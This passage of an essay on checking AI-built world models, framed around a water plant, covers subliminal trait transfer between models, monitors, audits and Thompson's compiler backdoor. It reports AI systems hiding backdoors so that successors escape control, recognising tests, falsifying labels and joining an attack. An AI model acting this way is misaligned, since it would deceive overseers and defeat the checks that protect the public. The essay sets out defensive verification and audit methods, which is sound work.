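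Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained a whole model, though a much smaller one. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures. For students that learned from numbers, transfer was still much stronger when teacher and student came from the same model. In that case, 97% of students favoured the chosen animal more than every control student did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in starting parameters and in the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. In one family of models, the frequency of each number was enough to produce between 40% and 92% of the effect.

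When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from its finished text, a shared origin no longer gave a consistent advantage. In this setting, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) adds that misalignment can transfer even when the teacher only scores text that the student wrote. Developers who used the old supplier only to mark the new one's answers could therefore pass on traits they did not intend to.

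Testing the old supplier for a bias may not reveal how much of that bias it would pass on. Tang and colleagues gave teacher models a preference through documents that stated it either at the beginning or at the end. The two groups of teachers were about equally biased, but those given documents with the preference at the beginning passed on much less of it. Most of the detailed experiments used small models and harmless preferences. The strongest transfers between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

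Egan and colleagues propose a way to look for an inherited trait without knowing what it is. One teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, and the researchers train a fresh copy of the same base model on each. The parameter changes that teach a skill vary from task to task, but the change that carries the trait stays nearly the same. Suppose the trait moves the parameters by an average of 1 with a variance of 0.01, and a skill moves them by 10 with a variance of 25. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.4 for the skill, so the trait stands out even though its average is ten times smaller. The researchers then move the parameters further in the direction this calculation picks out and watch how the model behaves. The method recovered animal preferences in a language model, but it returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so people have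 to judge whether the result is a trait.

None of these experiments tested a Scientist AI or used tagged records, and they concern preferences, not factual errors. Transfer was strongest when the model that produced the data was related to the one that learned from it, a condition that the plan to train the Predictor from scratch removes. Early versions may not have this protection, because Bengio expects to build some of them by further training existing models. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he also agreed with a plan to have language models pick out good data, label who said what, and propose verified facts, with some human oversight. If the model that labels the data is related to the one that learns from it, the condition applies again.

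### Should an untrusted AI design its successor?

Bengio asks companies not to use an untrusted AI system to design the next generation, and calls the practice "the most crazy, dangerous bet". He fears that such a system could hide backdoors in code too complicated for people to read in full, and that these backdoors would help later versions escape control. He would not accept good behaviour in a test as proof of honesty, because advanced systems often recognise tests. He plans for Scientist AI to help with research on more capable AI, among other uses, but he wants very strong evidence of honesty first.

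OpenAI plans to hand much of this work to its own models. In October 2025 it announced that it was aiming for an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The case for using AI in safety research is that people can check the results. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment work, argued in 2022 that evaluating such research is easier than producing it. If so, people could benefit from an AI's ideas without trusting the AI. Formal proofs are the clearest example, because a small checking program can reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it. A chemist can likewise test an AI's method for measuring ammonia by trying it on samples of known concentration. Another reason to use AI is that safety research would fall behind without it if companies go on using AI to make their systems more capable.

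This argument is convincing for outputs that people can check completely, but much of the work of building a supplier produces outputs that they cannot. Suppose an AI labels a million records for the next supplier and falsifies 20 of them. A reviewer who reads 10,000 at random and recognises every false label she sees has only an 18% chance of finding at least one. Such falsification is plausible, since falsified labels were among the misbehaviours in the case studies that Anthropic presented in July 2026.

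Developers could have another AI read all million records. Bengio sees a dilemma, because a capable AI may outwit a small monitor, while a monitor as capable as the system it watches may be no more trustworthy than that system. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, expects companies to fully automate AI research and then justify their confidence by reporting that the AI monitored itself and flagged nothing.

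### A first system that people can check

Trust could pass from one generation to the next if people had good reason to trust the first system and each step preserved that reason. The first system would have to be simple enough for people to check completely. At the plant, it might choose among 200 theories of the river that chemists had written out, with published prior probabilities. A short program can calculate the posterior exactly, and a second team could check the result with its own program. Such a supplier would miss any hazard not on the list, but people would know why it gave each answer.

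The next step is harder because the first system cannot judge theories that nobody listed, and proposing such theories is what makes a more capable supplier worth building. If the two systems agree on the 200 known theories, the managers learn little about the new ones. Evidence for the new supplier has to come from a source other than the old one, such as fresh measurements of the river.

In a hypothetical example, each new supplier has a 5% chance of acquiring a hidden flaw and also inherits any flaw its predecessor had. A check catches a flaw 80% of the time, and the developers then start again with a sound supplier. An outside check tests for inherited flaws again in every generation, so the chance that the current supplier is flawed settles at about 1.2%. If the predecessor does the checking, and a flawed predecessor always approves a flawed successor, a flaw that is missed once is never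 caught, and the chance rises to about 10% after ten generations and 40% after fifty.

The 1.2% figure depends on the outside check having an independent chance of success in each generation. A check that cannot detect a particular flaw will miss it in every generation. A second company's AI may not help much if it tends to make the same errors as the supplier's.

Compilers can have a version of this problem. Ken Thompson's compromised compiler put its flaw into every new version of itself, even when the new version's source code was clean. David A. Wheeler's test is to build the compiler from its source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to build it again, and compare the final program bit by bit with the suspect one. This works because a compiler can give exactly the same output every time. Two AI systems trained from different random starts will have different parameters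 even if both are sound, so developers could compare only their behavior.

Developers could still borrow the idea by training a second version of each new supplier without its predecessor's help, using only records the predecessor never labelled, filled in or influenced. If the two versions disagreed about hot days, chemists would know where to take samples. A full second training run might be too expensive, but comparing two smaller models could reveal some of the differences. The method works only if the plant has kept such records since before the first supplier was introduced, and if someone continues to measure things the current river model ignores.

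## How can an AI-built world model be tested without trusting its builder?

A chemist can measure the river on a hot afternoon and check whether the reading fits the river model without knowing anything about the AI that built it. The managers have several other tests that don't depend on the AI's honesty or competence, but which ones they can use depends on the kind of model it delivers.

### Six levels of world model

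Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by safety on six levels. Their definitions of levels 2 to 4 include a check. For the other levels, the table gives the check that the definition allows.

| Level | World model | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI's design | How the AI behaves in tests |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can run but not read | Its forecasts, against measurements |
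| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models | How much credence it gives to specific models that people wrote |
| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly machine-made | Every part, read by experts in the subject |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | The proof and the physics it starts from |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | The specification and the proof |

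Bengio's 2024 proposal, a forerunner of Scientist AI, has been placed at level 2, or at level 4 if the model passes additional checks. The 2025 design probably also belongs at level 2, because it would deliver a weighted collection of causal theories. The 2026 Predictor only answers questions, so a supplier that delivered only its answers would be closer to level 1. People could still ask it how likely a known theory is, but they would have no theories to read.

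At the plant, a river model from Scientist AI would start at level 2 and reach level 3 once chemists had read every entry. It could not reach level 4, because nobody can derive the behaviour of farmers and factory owners from physical law.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

A model trained on the plant's records will usually reproduce them, so the managers need to test it against outcomes that didn't exist when the supplier finished it. They can record the final model's forecasts for the coming summer in a file that neither they nor the supplier can change. The file should also state which measurement will test each forecast and what result will count as failure.

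Suppose the model gives a range for the peak chlorine demand on each of 20 days and claims that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the claim is right, about two of the true values should fall outside their ranges. If the days are also independent, six or more will fall outside only about 1% of the time, so the managers could agree beforehand to reject the model if that happens.

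Researchers can easily record a decision rule after the test it was supposed to precede. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested a neural network that predicts how the four-legged robot ANYmal D will move, and wrote down many of the decision rules before running the tests they governed. One rule, however, was added to the project's version-control system 2.9 hours after the runs had finished, so Singh withdrew the claim that it was registered in advance. The dates of the other rules come from Singh's own records. Singh was the sole author, worked with AI assistance and used no physical robot, and nobody has independently reproduced the study.

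Forecasts should also reach as far ahead as the certificate does, because small errors can grow when a simulator uses its own predictions as input. Singh compared a network trained to predict one step ahead from true data with one trained on its own eight-step forecasts. The first had 10% less error at one step, but twice as much at 100 steps and five times as much at 368. Engineers simulate 100 steps, or two seconds of movement, when they train the robot's controller. Deleting the smallest 30% of a network's weights had a similar effect. The smaller network kept 90% of the original's advantage over a forecast of no change at one step and 39% at 100 steps, but was worse than that forecast at 368. A river model that is accurate ten minutes ahead may likewise be inaccurate a week ahead.

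Registering forecasts before the test exposes a model that fits only the records it was built from, and it prevents anyone from choosing a flattering measure of accuracy afterwards. It doesn't test how the model handles events that don't occur during the test. For example, a model that omits algal blooms can still pass if the summer is too cool for them.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a model is wrong about one decision in 10,000. The chance that 30,000 independent trials reveal no error is

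(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0498

or just under 5%. The managers could therefore be 95% confident, after 30,000 trials without a failure, that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. In general, the number of clean trials they need is about three divided by the error rate, which is where the earlier figure of three million for one in a million came from. If one trial fails, the 30,000 rises to about 47,000.

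Dalrymple and colleagues use a looser standard in an example about a self-driving vehicle. If it covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, they infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a vehicle that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. With 95% confidence, the record shows only that the rate is below three failures per million miles. They also warn that the record could stop applying if other drivers got used to such vehicles and drove more aggressively around them. The factory upstream of the plant could change its practices in the same way.

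The plant makes 30,000 decisions in about seven months, but consecutive decisions face much the same water, so they are not independent trials. If conditions change about once a day, the plant has only 208 independent trials, and a record with no errors supports only an error rate below about 1.4% per day. Singh at first made the same mistake, counting 3,200 overlapping test runs as separate evidence when they came from only four independent runs. The worst 5% of the runs accounted for 92.6% of the total error, and all of that error came from two short stretches of data that the test had sampled repeatedly.

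Random trials are also unlikely to catch a distorter who changes only a few entries. The problem is worse at level 1, where nobody can read the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone can plant a backdoor in a trained model and make the backdoor cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

The managers can't sample every entry often enough, so they should concentrate on the ones the certificate relies on most. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents, whose success often depends on a few critical steps. Its method infers the probability an agent implicitly gives to one event from the agent's choices between aiming for exactly r occurrences in n attempts and aiming for r + 1. As r rises, a competent agent changes its preference at a point that reveals the probability. With a true probability of 30% and 49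 attempts, a perfect agent's change of preference gives an estimate of 31%. If the agent's success rate is always within 2% of the best achievable, the paper's theorem limits the error to about 1.5 percentage points.

This is far too coarse for the plant, which would need goals of about half a million attempts to estimate a probability to within one in a million. The certification step also needs the true probability as an input, so it can only confirm entries that chemists have already measured.

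### Changing the dose on purpose

Some errors stay hidden however long people watch the plant, because its operators have always behaved the same way. In the earlier example, they added 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre to clean water and 4 to dirty water, so the model wrongly predicted that a smaller dose leaves more chlorine at the outlet. Another year of data from the same operators would also fit that prediction.

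A chemist can expose the model's error in a morning by dosing three jars of dirty water at 2, 4 and 6 milligrams per litre. This water can use up 3.2 milligrams per litre, so 0, 0.8 and 2.8 remain. The faulty model predicts 1.0 for the first jar and even less for the others.

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as an action-coverage gap. Most learned simulators train on logs in which one kind of decision-maker, such as a human driver, chose every action. They are reliable only for the situations and actions in those logs. To test a new system, the simulator has to predict the results of actions that system would choose, including ones the human rarely took. The doses to test in the jars are therefore the ones the dosing AI would pick, especially where operators would have picked something else.

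Records of good operation also contain few failures. Singh trained simulators on part of a 200-second recording in which a robot walked without falling, then trained controllers inside them. The simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but the controllers fell in all 80 episodes run in a separate physics model. The records of a plant that has never run short of chlorine have the same gap, so some tests need to produce shortages deliberately, in a side tank whose water reaches nobody.

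Jars and side tanks don't reproduce everything in a river, and the managers can't experiment on rain or a factory owner. For those parts of the model, they have to rely on observation and the other tests.

### Testing a simulator before accepting its verdicts

Oefinger and colleagues developed their proposal for robotics, where researchers have begun to evaluate control systems inside AI-generated simulations. Engineers traditionally test an untrusted controller in a simulator they built and validated against physics. When the simulator is learned, it needs validating as well as the controller, and existing procedures for approving simulators assume that people can compare them with an independent reference.

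The proposal has five stages, and a simulator has to pass each one before the next:

- It produces realistic output.
- It responds to the controller's actions, so different actions lead to different results.
- It declares the conditions and the length of forecast for which it is valid, matches reality within them, and refuses to answer outside them.
- People can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the controller under test.
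- Within the declared conditions, good results in simulation predict good results in reality.

A verdict counts as evidence that a system is safe only at the last stage. For the plant, the first stage would require the model to produce realistic chlorine curves, and the second would require those curves to change with the dose. A model that passed both could still be wrong about how much they change. At the third stage, it would have to reject questions about water above 22 °C.

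Oefinger and colleagues applied the early stages to two AI systems that generate driving videos, Vista and Epona, using 400 clips covering eight manoeuvres. For the first stage, they measured how far the generated videos were from real ones. For the second, they commanded a manoeuvre and used a separate, pretrained network to identify the manoeuvre in the video and estimate the car's path.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
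|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre (chance is 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest forecast with the car, on average, within half a lane of that path | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced the more realistic video, but Epona followed commands better and for twice as long. Someone choosing a simulator by its realism would have picked Vista, even though it responded less reliably to the controller.

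The comparison involves only two systems, which differ in design, training data and size, so it shows that realism and responsiveness do not always go together but not how often they differ. It covers the first two stages and only the forecast length in the third, where it compares each video with the command, not with a real car. Oefinger and colleagues add that no general method yet exists for defining a simulator's valid conditions and reliably detecting inputs outside them, and that real failure data for the fourth stage are scarce.

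Singh's results support testing a simulator through the controllers it is used to judge or train. Singh made 18 versions of a working robot simulator, each adjusted slightly on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's movement one and eight steps ahead better than the original, yet controllers trained in 13 of them failed to walk. A more useful test was to take a controller already known to walk and see how well it did in each version. The resulting ranking correlated at about 0.8 with how well the newly trained controllers walked. Singh cautions that the test may only have measured how far each version had moved from the original.

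The plant could run a version of this test because its current dosing method has a long history. Before using the river model to certify the dosing AI, the managers could simulate the operators' existing rules in it and compare the results with what happened. If the model shows frequent breaches under rules that have worked for 20 years, or none under rules that have sometimes failed, it isn't fit for certifying the dosing AI.

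### Checking the model against what people already know

At level 2, people check whether the model gives enough credence to theories they already hold. Chemists could write five accounts of how river water uses up chlorine, one of which includes algal blooms, and ask the supplier for the probability of each. In an earlier example, someone chose a formal language that made the clause about blooms ten bits long, which cut its probability from 11% to 0.1%. Chemists who knew that blooms occur in a third of similar rivers would question the 0.1%.

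Testers would also need to check that the exported model matches the supplier's answer. If the supplier gives an 11% probability that blooms are possible, and each run of the model draws one theory at random, blooms should be possible in about 11 of every 100 runs. If they are possible in none, the supplier has left out of its model a possibility that it reports when asked.

Credence in a published theory may also show only that the supplier read the publication. A harder test would use information the supplier could not have read, such as unpublished measurements from the same river. The check would still cover only theories that people have thought of, and if the textbooks are wrong, the check favours a supplier that repeats them.

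Reading the model itself reveals more, because the chemists don't need a rival theory in mind. A diagram of causes would show them an arrow from dose to outlet but none from organic matter, or a night operator who doesn't exist. They could also check whether the model leaves out anything in the water that reacts with chlorine. Reading the model catches errors that a consistency check cannot, since a consistent model may describe the wrong situation, as Djaffal and colleagues found with simple games.

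How much of a world model people can inspect depends on its design. Wang and colleagues point out that models which compress the world into an internal code may hide hazards or blur them together. Anyone can inspect the output of models that generate video, but a realistic picture can conceal errors in causality or physics.

Reading is also slow. At ten minutes each, 1,000 entries would take one chemist about four working weeks. But many errors involve two entries that each look reasonable but make no sense together, and checking all 499,500 pairs at one minute each would take about four working years.

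Someone who knows the subject can find data errors that software misses. While rebuilding the robot simulator, Singh noticed that all 12 commands to the robot's joints were exactly zero whenever the recording restarted. The robot's controller could not have produced exact zeros, so each row had to hold the command that led to the state beside it, not the one that came after. The released testing code had paired every state with the command from one row earlier. This mismatch had raised the measured one-step-ahead error by 55%, and neither the code nor summary plots showed any sign of it.

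### Deriving the model from physics

A level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law. This means that it may group many physical states together, but it must allow everything that physics allows to happen to any of them.

Suppose the physics of the treatment tank implies that 2% to 5% of the chlorine disappears in ten minutes. A simplified model treats every level from 0.80 to 1.00 milligrams per litre as one state. Ten minutes later, the real level could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.98. A model that allows 0.75 to 1.00 is sound, though its range is slightly wider than necessary. One that allows 0.80 to 0.98 is unsound, because a tank that started at 0.80 and lost 5% would fall below that range. A proof checker would reject any attempted proof that this second model is sound.

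The supplier could write this proof itself, but people still have to state the physics correctly and say which real tank the model describes. The proof would then catch invented mechanisms, arithmetic errors and ranges that are too narrow.

A model built from physical law cannot supply facts that physics doesn't contain. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic, which also depends on the state of human cells. Likewise, somebody has to measure the amount of organic matter in tomorrow's water or put a range on it. The researchers also expect the computation to be immense, and suggest combining smaller models into larger ones, much as science describes a fluid in terms of molecules and a molecule in terms of atoms. Modelling a water tank this way might be feasible, but modelling a river with farms along it is not.

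### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's remedy

All these tests assume that the model the chemists read is the one the verifier uses. Programmers have known since the 1970s that this kind of assumption can fail. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, which a computer runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how to hide a flaw in a compiler's binary without leaving a trace in its source.

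Thompson first changed the compiler so that it recognised the login program and added a secret password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this, so he added a second change that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new binary. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the altered binary got another altered binary.

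Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson successfully tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Wheeler's remedy, outlined earlier, needs a second, unrelated compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, its source s and the second compiler T, and let c(s, X) be the binary that compiler X produces from source s. The test has two steps:

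1. Compile s with T to get c(s, T). This binary will usually differ from A, because a different compiler produced it, but it should do the same job.
2. Use that program to compile s again, which gives c(s, c(s, T)). If A is clean, this should match A bit for bit.

A plays no part in producing the final binary, so it can't reinsert its flaw. T can be slow, and it can contain flaws, provided they don't affect this result in the same way as A's. To make that likely, Wheeler suggests choosing a T that comes from different developers, runs on a different kind of computer, or predates A. The developers of an older T could hardly have planned an attack on a program that didn't exist yet.

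A match proves only that the binary corresponds to the source. The source may still contain a malicious instruction, but people can then find it by reading. The test also depends on an exact match, because Wheeler considers it extremely difficult to show that small differences are harmless when an adversary may have put them there.

### How far does a second model help?

An exact comparison is possible for one part of the plant's process, the software that translates the file the chemists read into the form the verifier uses. A second team could write its own translator to the same output format, and any difference between the two results would reveal a fault in one of them.

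Reproducing the supplier is harder. If its developers controlled every source of randomness, another team could in principle repeat the training and compare the parameters exactly. A match would be good evidence that the published code and records really produced this supplier, but it would not reveal gaps in the records, and the repeat run would cost as much as the original training.

Two independently built models of the river should differ somewhat even if both builders are honest. A mismatch between binaries means that something is wrong, but some mismatch between river models is normal, and the managers would have to decide how much to tolerate. On an ordinary day, two good models might differ by one percentage point about the chance of a low reading. The plant's certificate needs errors of about one in a million per decision, so a distortion 10,000 times that size could go unnoticed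 within the normal disagreement.

A second model is more useful for finding where to measure. Suppose the supplier's model predicts a chlorine demand of 1.3 milligrams at 26 °C and one built from a warmer river's records predicts 2.4. The managers can't tell which is right, but a chemist can warm a sample and measure the demand. In the earlier example, 50 random tests among 1,000 entries had a 5% chance of finding the missing clause about blooms, whereas a single test of the largest disagreement could find it.

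The robot simulator contains five predictors and uses the amount by which they disagree as its measure of uncertainty. Singh found that disagreement was very good at ranking forecasts by reliability, with a correlation of 0.90 with the actual error after 100 steps. But it badly understated the size of the errors. A range of one standard deviation should contain the truth about 68% of the time, but the ranges from the five predictors contained it 4.6% of the time. One reason is that each predictor shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Five networks that Singh trained separately were twice as well calibrated, but their ranges were still far too narrow. The managers could therefore use disagreement to decide where to take samples, but not to estimate the model's error.

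The river model should also be separate from the system it helps to certify. Wang and colleagues observe that some recent designs use the same network to predict the future and choose actions, or share parameters between the two jobs, so a single fault can affect both. If the dosing AI and the river model shared a component that did not account for blooms, the dosing AI would choose unsafe doses on hot days and the river model would show them as safe.

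### Watching the model in use

Testing can continue after the plant starts running, because each sensor reading can be checked against the model's forecast. The managers need a rule, agreed in advance, for withdrawing the certificate when the forecasts fail, or they will be tempted to explain away each failure.

One such rule compares the certified model with a rival. After each reading, the software divides the probability the rival gave that reading by the probability the certified model gave it, then multiplies a running product, which starts at 1, by the result. If the certified model is correct, the average of this product never rises above 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. The managers can withdraw the certificate if the product reaches 1,000.

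On the first hot afternoon, for instance, the certified model gives a low outlet reading a probability of 0.1%, and a rival model that includes blooms gives it 30%. One low reading multiplies the product by 300, and a second takes it to 90,000. The certificate would end within 20 minutes of the problem's start, and the plant would switch to its backup rule. Readings equally likely under both models would leave the product unchanged, so a cool summer would be no evidence for or against the certified model.

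This rule detects only errors that some rival predicts, and it responds only after the first bad readings. That may be acceptable at the plant if the operators can stop the water before it reaches the town, but it would not be at a laboratory where the first failure releases a pathogen.

Singh tested whether alarms based only on the robot simulator's internal signs, such as whether the predicted joint angles agreed with the predicted joint speeds, could detect when its forecasts were going wrong. One alarm did no better than chance, and another did worse than counting how many steps the forecast had run. Correcting the simulator with true data whenever an alarm sounded left about 10% more error than making the same number of corrections on a fixed schedule. The plant's alarms should do better because they can compare forecasts with real measurements, but it would still be safer to take laboratory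 samples at set times than to wait for an alarm.

The certificate should also expire whenever the model changes. Singh found that after 20 small training updates on new data, at the original learning rate, the robot simulator no longer produced controllers that could walk, even though its short-range forecasts had improved. If the supplier revises the river model after a hot summer, the managers can't carry over the old test results, even if the new forecasts look much better. They would have to register new forecasts, repeat the jar tests and run the old dosing rules through the revised model before the verifier issued another certificate.

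## Who should audit the model, and what makes an audit independent?

Someone has to choose the jar tests, read the results and decide whether the river model is good enough for the verifier to use. The supplier's developer knows the model best but loses a sale if the model is rejected, and the managers want their certificate. An outside auditor could do this instead, but even one with no ties to the developer can repeat the supplier's mistakes.

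### People, money, data, methods and tools

An auditor's staff may have worked for the developer or hope to work there. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, publishes AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator due to join the developer next month could pass it.

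Government auditors can have ties too. The US government's AI evaluator, CAISSI, is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, notes that Bengio chaired a report for the British government, joined the advisory board of a public funding programme and leads a LawZero project that the programme funds. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but asks who checks them in combination. If LawZero became the supplier, a town should ask the same question before accepting one of LawZero's government funders as its auditor.

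An auditor can depend financially on a developer without owning shares in it. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. An auditor who wants to renew its contract or keep its access to the model has a reason to be lenient.

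Independence of data means the auditor can get evidence the developer didn't select. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work*, outside investigators struggled to get the full dataset and could not query the model involved. An auditor at the plant who saw only the supplier's records of cool summers would probably conclude that the model fits the river well.

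An audit needs its own methods, because an auditor who reruns the developer's validation procedure will inherit its gaps. The developer should also be unable to predict the whole audit. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio compares AI systems under test to drivers who learn where the speed detectors are and slow down only there.

The auditor's tools include the software that cleans the records and any AI that helps read the model. Suppose a town hires and pays a university chemist who has never worked for the developer, and gives her measurements from its own laboratory. She has 1,000 entries to check, so she asks a commercial AI to review each one. If that AI was built from the same base model as the AI that supplied the model, or was trained on much of the same text, her methods and tools are no longer independent, and she may not know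 it.

The cost can be large. Say the river model has a 1% chance of omitting a critical hazard, and a reviewer with unrelated blind spots would catch 80% of such omissions. The audit would then leave a 0.2% chance of an undetected omission. But if the reviewing AI shares the supplier's blind spot 90% of the time and catches 80% of the remaining omissions, the chance is

1% × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.92%

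so the audit has achieved almost nothing. Buying the second AI from another company may not fix this, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

The chemist can still use the AI to look for faults. If it reports that an entry has the wrong sign, she can test that entry in a jar. But if it reports no faults in the other 999, she has no particular entry to test, and relying on that result means trusting the AI.

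### How aviation treats software tools

Aircraft engineers have rules for this kind of reliance because they use software tools to write and check other software. DO-178C is the standard for developing aircraft software, and *AC 20-115D* (2017), from the US regulator, the FAA, explains how manufacturers can use it. A companion document, DO-330, covers tool qualification, the process of showing that engineers can rely on a tool. Qualification aims for "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the work the tool replaces, according to a passage of DO-178C quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

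The effort needed to qualify a tool depends on what an error in it could do. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, describes the resulting tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. Software level A covers programs whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D covers those whose failure would have minor effects.

| What could go wrong | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
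|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool inserts an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| The tool misses an error, and engineers have used its result to justify dropping other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| The tool misses an error, but engineers have dropped only the check that it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Engineers don't need to qualify a tool if they verify its output independently of it. For tools that only look for errors, *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, an explanatory paper without the force of official guidance, adds that the independent check also has to confirm the activity the tool replaced.

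These rules don't apply to water plants, but the managers could borrow them. The AI that searches for proofs would need no qualification, because the proof checker tests its output completely. The river model is harder to classify. If the verifier uses it only to check a finished dosing AI, a gap in the model can make the verifier miss an unsafe dose. If the developers also train the dosing AI inside the model, or keep revising it until it passes, the gap can affect the doses, which is closer to inserting an error. For the most critical software, aviation would then require TQL-1 instead of TQL-4 or TQL-5. If the managers stop hourly water tests because they have a certificate, they are also using the model's result to justify dropping other work.

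At TQL-1, the tool's developers must show how they specified, designed, wrote and tested it, about as strictly as for the aircraft software itself. A company could do this for the supplier's training code but not for billions of learned parameters, because nobody wrote a specification for them. The theorem by Bengio and colleagues offers a different kind of evidence about the builder, but it depends on quantities nobody has measured. That leaves the managers with aviation's other option, verifying the river model independently of the supplier.

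### How bank supervisors treat models

Verifying a model before use isn't enough when its subject changes. Banks, which use models to price loans and estimate losses, have more experience with that problem. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other main US bank regulators jointly replaced their 2011 guidance on these models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). It covers validation, monitoring and products that banks buy from vendors, according to KPMG (2026). RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists effective independent challenge and documentation throughout a model's life among the guidance's main demands.

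Under the 2011 guidance, an effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Influence is easy to forget at the plant. A chemist may have no stake in the result and know the river well, but her audit is worthless if the managers can ignore it, so she needs the power to stop the verifier from using the model. A town that buys a river model would also remain responsible for checking it, however good the supplier's reputation, and would have to keep checking it as the river changed.

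The regulators expect the current guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes, but covers other AI models. If a bank bought an economic model that an AI had written as a set of equations, the guidance would probably cover the equations but might not cover the AI. The regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

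### What the audit laws cover

Illinois has gone furthest among US states in requiring independent audits. From 2028, its law SB 315 requires developers that make the most advanced AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million to commission an audit every year, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the auditor must show technical expertise in AI safety, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law requires screening for conflicts of interest. According to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

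Under the clause that DLA Piper (2026) quotes, the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the section on safety frameworks. These frameworks cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance, according to the state's summary of the bill in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A company could therefore pass the audit while selling a river model that leaves out ammonia. LawZero would probably fall outside the law, because its latest funding commitment, reported in Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026), is up to 300 million Canadian dollars in total, far below the threshold for a single year's revenue.

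California's AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, while a companion law, SB 813, governs organisations that verify AI systems (CIO Dive). The registry could help a town find an auditor, but California's law on advanced AI doesn't require independent audits. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two bills, he asked a group of experts to consider whether the state should define an adequate audit.

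In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents, according to Libnanews' *AI*. The providers do this evaluation themselves. Those that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also agree to give qualified independent evaluators enough access, information and time, according to an auditing institute that MINT Lab cites. These duties might apply to a very capable supplier AI but not to a model of one river, which isn't general-purpose. The Act also classes AI used as a safety component in water supply as high-risk, which might cover the dosing AI.

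None of these laws appears to require an audit of a world model just because a verifier has used it in a certificate. The towns would have to write that requirement into their contracts or ask the water regulator to impose it.

### Who chooses the auditor and approves the report

In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord and promised, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary and doesn't name the auditors or set standards for what they should test. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define their own oversight.

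In a Berlin lecture that November, Bengio contrasted AI with aviation, construction and medicines, where companies must show independent evaluators that their products are safe. David Duvenaud, who once led a team evaluating alignment at Anthropic, says in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) that AI companies shouldn't be "grading their own homework". He thinks auditors need deep access, protection from retaliation and freedom from political capture.

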